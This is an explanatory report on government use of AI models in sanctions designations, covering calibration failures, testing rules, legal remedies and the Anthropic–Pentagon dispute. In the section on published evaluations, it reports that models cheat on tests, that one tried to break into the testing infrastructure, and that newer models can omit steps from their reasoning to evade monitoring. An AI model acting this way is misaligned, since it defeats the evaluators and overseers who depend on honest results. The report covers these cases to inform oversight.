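The 90 percent is an average over many cases, so Larkmoor in particular does not necessarily have a 90 percent chance of being one or the other. The rate could be 97 percent for companies in Dubai and 60 percent for those in Hong Kong. The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which roughly means that swapping the new case with any of the 1,000 old ones would not change the statistics. Evaders break that assumption when they change their methods. If the "solved" cases are really past designations, then 90 percent of the time the set will contain the decision OFAC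 would have made, which may be wrong.

The guarantee can fail even when the questions stay the same, if the model's settings change after calibration. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models on multiple-choice questions, aiming for sets that contained the right answer 90 percent of the time. The sets did so 90.2 percent of the time when the models ran with the settings used for calibration. When the settings differed, the average fell to 63.9 percent, and the worst result was 50.8 percent.

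One setting was temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible answers, and the other was how coarsely the computer rounds the model's internal numbers to save memory. A technician might change either without much thought. The damage varied a great deal between models and tasks, and some mismatches made the sets too cautious instead. Testers can calibrate separately for every setting and use the most cautious cut-off, but this makes the sets larger and sends more cases to analysts. A simpler precaution is to repeat the test whenever anyone changes the settings.

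Calibration can also fail when a model sees other models' wrong answers before it responds. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated open models that answered alone, then showed them a conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. The share of answer sets containing the truth fell from 90 to 74 percent. Hu and Su also tested a rule that acts on an answer if it is the only one left in the set and otherwise refers the question to a person. When the conversation had changed a right answer to a wrong one, the rule acted on the wrong answer 12 percent of the time for four models combined and 71 percent of the time for the largest single model.

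The conversations were fabricated for the experiment, and real colleagues rarely all agree on a wrong answer. But an agency's model may well receive other agencies' AI-assisted reports on Larkmoor before it answers. If the agency calibrated the model on files without such reports, the guarantee would apply to a situation that analysts rarely face.

### Evaluations that governments have published

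Much of the testing that governments have published concerns what AI models can do in general. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, summarised two years of tests in December 2025. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists tests of cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. An agency can learn from these results whether a model can find software flaws, but not whether the companies that the model calls "likely" fronts usually are fronts.

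Models sometimes cheat on tests. AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating, and estimated how much it missed by running it on examples that people had identified by hand. AISI treats the monitor's counts as a minimum. In one cyber test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the testing infrastructure, and set off a security alert. An agency that plants test cases should keep the answer key on a system that the model can't reach.

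Reading a model's written reasoning can't replace testing its answers against outcomes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their steps and can leave things out of their reasoning when told to.

An agency could adapt two published studies of intelligence work. It could score its software's forecasts the way Mandel and Barnes scored the Canadian analysts' forecasts. It could also repeat the German soldiers' exercise with a few false summaries planted among the true ones, to see whether the participants catch them.

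An agency could publish results of this kind without naming a company or revealing how it identified one. Readers would need to know how many cases the test included, how testers chose them, how many have a known outcome, how many errors the model made in each direction, and which version of the model the testers used.

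## Who is answerable when a system is wrong?

Suppose OFAC designates Larkmoor, a company that really does sell floor tiles, because a model misread a bank report. The government is legally answerable for the designation because OFAC's director or the Treasury Secretary signed it, and neither can shift the blame to the software. But nobody will have to answer for the mistake unless someone finds it. An agency might find it by testing the model beforehand, or Larkmoor might expose it by challenging the designation afterwards.

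### Rules for testing, and whom they exempt

Most American civilian agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget director issued in April 2025. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), lists uses of AI that agencies must presume to be "high-impact", including the "adjudication or enforcement of sanctions". The presumption applies if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision, even if a person reviews it.

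An agency must test a high-impact system before deploying it, monitor it afterwards, and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. Staff need training, a person must oversee the system, and people it affects should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or switch the system off.

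OMB Memorandum M-25-21 sets no maximum error rate. An agency must have a plan to stop using a system that does not perform "at an appropriate level", but the agency decides what that level is. At the Treasury, each bureau first judges which of its uses are high-impact, and a departmental board can overrule it. The *U.S. Department of the Treasury Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Malik, 2025) says the department expects to need no waivers and promises to suspend access to any system that breaks the rules.

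The term "principal basis" is open to interpretation. If a model picks Larkmoor out of 100,000 companies and investigators then build a case from bank records, OFAC could say the records are the principal basis, even though nobody would have investigated Larkmoor without the model. Small pilots are also exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations.

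The exemption for intelligence work matters more. Vought encourages intelligence agencies, which by law include the Treasury's Office of Intelligence and Analysis, to follow the high-impact rules but does not require it. The memorandum also excludes AI that is part of a national security system, such as a computer system for intelligence or military command. The same model could therefore need testing when an OFAC investigator uses it on an unclassified computer, but not when an intelligence analyst in the same department asks it about the same company. The classified side of STARS, OFAC's planned case system, might also be exempt.

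National security systems have their own rules, which are changing. The June 2026 memorandum that told agencies to buy AI faster also rescinded President Biden's memorandum on the subject and its accompanying guidance. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, the privacy group EPIC objects that the new text gives agencies little idea of how to protect people's rights, whereas the old framework set out concrete steps for doing so and prohibited certain uses.

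The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires testing and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. It leaves the details to a governance policy due within 90 days, in early September, and to standard testing methods due a month later. Neither is known to be public. Both may exist, since the memorandum provides for a classified annex and classified testing methods. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an intelligence agency has to keep a record of a model's output about Larkmoor.

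The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If police also use such a system for ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use. High-risk systems must meet accuracy standards, allow human override and log events automatically, and users must keep the logs for at least six months. These duties take effect in December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act does not list proposing names for a sanctions list as a high-risk use, so a foreign ministry's targeting tool might not be subject to these duties even without the national security exclusion.

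Britain has no general AI law. Government guidance tells departments to test their systems and keep meaningful human control. Central departments must also publish a record of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, with exemptions for national security. Data protection law lets people contest significant decisions that a machine makes alone. Larkmoor does not have this right because it is a company. Its owner does, but the right does not cover a designation that a minister approves, because the machine has not made that decision alone.

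| Rules | Testing | Human review | Records | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, M-25-21 (high-impact uses) | Before and after deployment | Required; appeals "when appropriate" | Signed impact assessment | Intelligence agencies, national security systems, small pilots |
| US, NSPM-11 | Required; methods not public | Agency heads accountable; details not public | Not public | Covers national security work only |
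| EU AI Act (high-risk uses, from December 2027) | Accuracy and robustness | A person must be able to override the system | Logs kept for at least six months | Systems solely for military, defence or national security use |
| UK guidance and data protection law | Expected of departments | On request, for decisions about people that a machine makes alone | Published transparency records | National security |

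### Getting off a list

Larkmoor's owner can ask OFAC to reconsider under federal regulations. He can argue that OFAC lacked a sufficient basis for its decision or that circumstances have changed, and he can offer remedies such as replacing a director. OFAC must reply in writing but has no deadline. He can also sue in federal court.

In the EU, most sanctions lists are adopted by the Council, which represents the member governments. The Council must give the target a statement of reasons. The target can then send objections or ask the EU's General Court, within two months, to annul the listing. In Britain, the target asks the minister to revoke the designation and can then go to the High Court, or the Court of Session in Scotland.

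| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence the government needs | Substantial evidence | A sufficiently solid factual basis | Reasonable grounds to suspect |
| Who sees secret evidence | The judge | Normally the target too, unless the court accepts the need for secrecy | The judge and a security-cleared special advocate |
| Compensation | None under the usual review statute | Possible after a serious breach of the law | Only if officials acted in bad faith |

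How a court treats secret evidence can decide a case. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, had his European assets frozen in 2001 after a United Nations committee listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled for him in 2008 because the EU had neither told him the evidence nor heard his side. The EU then sent him a summary of reasons and kept him on the list. In 2013 the court ruled for him again. It held that evidence had to support at least one of the reasons, and the authorities had produced none to rebut his denials. Authorities may ask to keep material from the target, but the judges decide whether secrecy is justified. If the authorities will not show the material to the court either, the judges rule without it.

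Kamaluddin Nabizada, whom OFAC designated over Iranian oil sales, lost his case in Washington in 2026 on classified evidence he could not read. If an AI model had misread an intercepted message in that file, he could not have pointed out the mistake. The judge might have missed it too, because an intelligence report written with AI can look like any other. There is no sign that such an error occurred in his case, though the procedure would not have revealed one.

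The European approach protects the innocent better, but a government that will not expose an informant may have to leave a real front company unsanctioned. The Court of Justice was also slow to help Kadi. He won his second judgment nearly twelve years after the freeze, and by then the United Nations had removed him from its list.

British special advocates can challenge secret evidence on the target's behalf, but they normally can't discuss it with him after reading it. An advocate could ask whether a model produced a piece of intelligence, which nobody does for the target in an American court. British judges still defer heavily to ministers. In July 2025, the UK Supreme Court held in *Shvidler* that judges must decide for themselves whether a sanction is proportionate but should give the government a wide margin. It upheld sanctions on a British businessman by four votes to one.

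Successfully challenging a sanctions listing seldom brings much money. The EU's General Court awarded €50,000 to Safa Nicu Sepahan, an Iranian company that the Council had listed without evidence, for the damage to its reputation. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside a designation but not award damages.

### Would Larkmoor find out about the AI?

Larkmoor would probably never learn that a model had been involved. Vought notes that M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so the company couldn't sue OFAC merely for skipping a test. It could check the Treasury's public inventory of AI uses, but that describes systems, not the cases they handled, and omits intelligence agencies and national security systems.

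Even the use of an unclassified chatbot might barely appear in the public record. The *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* lets agencies report common uses collectively, including writing first drafts, summarising long reports and searching an agency's information. If an OFAC investigator used a chatbot to summarise two hundred pages on Larkmoor, the public record might show only that Treasury staff use AI for summaries. Agencies must list high-impact uses separately and, for those in full operation, report whether people can appeal. They can withhold an entry that is exempt from disclosure under freedom of information law, but not merely to avoid embarrassment.

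European claimants would do little better. The Council's statement of reasons has to explain why it listed a company, but not how a member government first noticed the company. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation only for some decisions based on high-risk systems.

A simple remedy would be for investigators to record in the evidentiary memorandum which model they used, which version, and what they asked it. That part could stay classified, so the government would not have to tell Larkmoor's owner how it had found him. A judge who saw it could still ask whether anyone had checked the model's answer against the original document.

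### What the Treasury counts as an error

Published statistics might show how common mistakes are, even if individual cases rarely expose them. The closest US figure is the Treasury's share of designations released on time and without errors, which was 98 percent in fiscal 2024 and 99 percent in fiscal 2025. The target is 90 percent.

The Treasury does not define "error", but the term most naturally means a mistake in the published entry, such as a misspelt name or a wrong date of birth. The target supports that reading, because the Treasury is unlikely to accept one designation in ten falling on an innocent party. The measure also combines lateness with error, so the remaining 1 percent could all be announcements that came out a day late. The department adds that information on how it validates its measures "will be developed".

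A more useful measure would be how often OFAC reconsidered a designation and concluded that the original evidence was wrong. This would still miss innocent companies that never applied for reconsideration, perhaps because they could not afford a lawyer.

### What the list clean-up shows

By the fourth round of the sanctions list clean-up that began in May 2026, OFAC had removed or updated more than 1,100 listings, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Announces Fourth Round of Sanctions Modernization Actions*. That total is not a count of wrongful designations, even though the clean-up looks like an admission of error. OFAC removed only 160 listings in the first two rounds, and those removals included scrapped ships and dead people, who may have been correctly listed while they were alive.

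The total also combines removals with updates. When OFAC adds a date of birth to a vague entry, the entry becomes easier to match, which suggests that banks had been stopping some innocent people with the same name. OFAC is not conceding that it chose the wrong person, so the clean-up is better evidence of past screening errors than of past designation errors.

OFAC's 1,100 changes to the list don't show that the remaining entries are sound. OFAC set out to modernize the list, and nothing indicates that it re-examined the evidence against each living target. To estimate the rate of wrongful designations, it would have to draw a random sample of current entries and give the files to reviewers who had no part in the original decisions. It could start by publishing how many of the changes were updates, how many removed dead or defunct targets, and how many followed a finding that the original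 case was weak.

### When the model itself goes away

A government that tests a model thoroughly can still lose the benefit of that testing if its access ends suddenly. The US Treasury lost access to Anthropic's model, Claude, in March 2026. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using its products for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, declared the company a supply chain risk. Treasury Secretary Bessent announced on 2 March that his department was ending all use of the products, and its staff had no access by the end of that week, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Treasury's uses of Claude are not public.

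The military could not switch away from Claude immediately. Central Command used it to help plan strikes on Iran hours after the president's order, according to The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026), which relies on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. The Pentagon had given itself six months to phase the models out.

The government argues that it can't rely on a supplier that reserves a say over lawful military operations. In a memorandum, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, and that the model could contain hidden biases or "drift" as the company added data. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, makes the government's argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its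 business, but thinks that keeping control over lawful uses creates operational uncertainty.

Anthropic answers that its limits are only written terms. It cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare and had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also argued that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly.

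The California court accepted most of this on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and set the designation aside. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic, which might secretly change a future model before delivering it. The judge noted that the Pentagon tests each new model before approving it, and that the record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss such a change.

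That fear is harder to dismiss on technical grounds than on legal ones, because tests can miss a rare fault. But the same risk of missed faults applies to every company that sells models to the government, including those that accept all its terms.

Hegseth had also used a second law, and Anthropic challenged that move separately in the federal appeals court in Washington. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Katsas worried at the May hearing that "the model is still unpredictable". On 25 September he wrote the majority opinion in a 2–1 ruling for the Pentagon, which found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

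On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), so the September ruling stands for now. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

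The facts in the California case help explain how long a test result stays valid. The Claude models on Pentagon systems are static, so Anthropic can't update one like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. An error rate measured on an installed copy therefore remains valid for that copy, as long as its settings and the kind of case it handles stay the same. An agency that uses a model through a supplier's online service has less assurance, because the supplier may replace the model on its own schedule.

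Two models with the same brand name can also behave differently. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. Users can see when a model refuses a prompt, but they would get no warning if a replacement model missed more front companies.

Switching suppliers can greatly change error rates. In Huyut's test of sanctions alerts, a bank that replaced Gemma with DeepSeek would have sent nearly thirty times as many innocent customers for further review. Smith and colleagues found that a newer model isn't always better at a given task.

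An agency can test a replacement model on its solved cases in an afternoon, but the model's training text may include some of the outcomes. Live forecasts avoid that problem, but if only 100 resolve each year, a good check of calibration could take four years. By then the agency will probably have changed models again. M-25-21 requires agencies to reassess a high-impact system after a modification that makes earlier evaluations misleading, but they would still have to wait for live forecasts to resolve.

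Withdrawing a model also destroys evidence. Suppose Larkmoor sues in 2028 over a 2026 designation, and the agency has since deleted the model that flagged Larkmoor. Nobody can test whether that model would have flagged an honest tile importer with the same records, and the only evidence left is the agency's log.

The White House memorandum of June 2026 is meant to reduce dependence on suppliers. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially change a model they depend on without the government's approval. They must also bring in models from several companies. The approval rule would not have helped the Treasury in March, because the government itself withdrew the model. The memorandum may even make such withdrawals more common, since it directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up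 to a year. A second supplier would reduce the disruption only if the agency had already tested that supplier's model on the same task.
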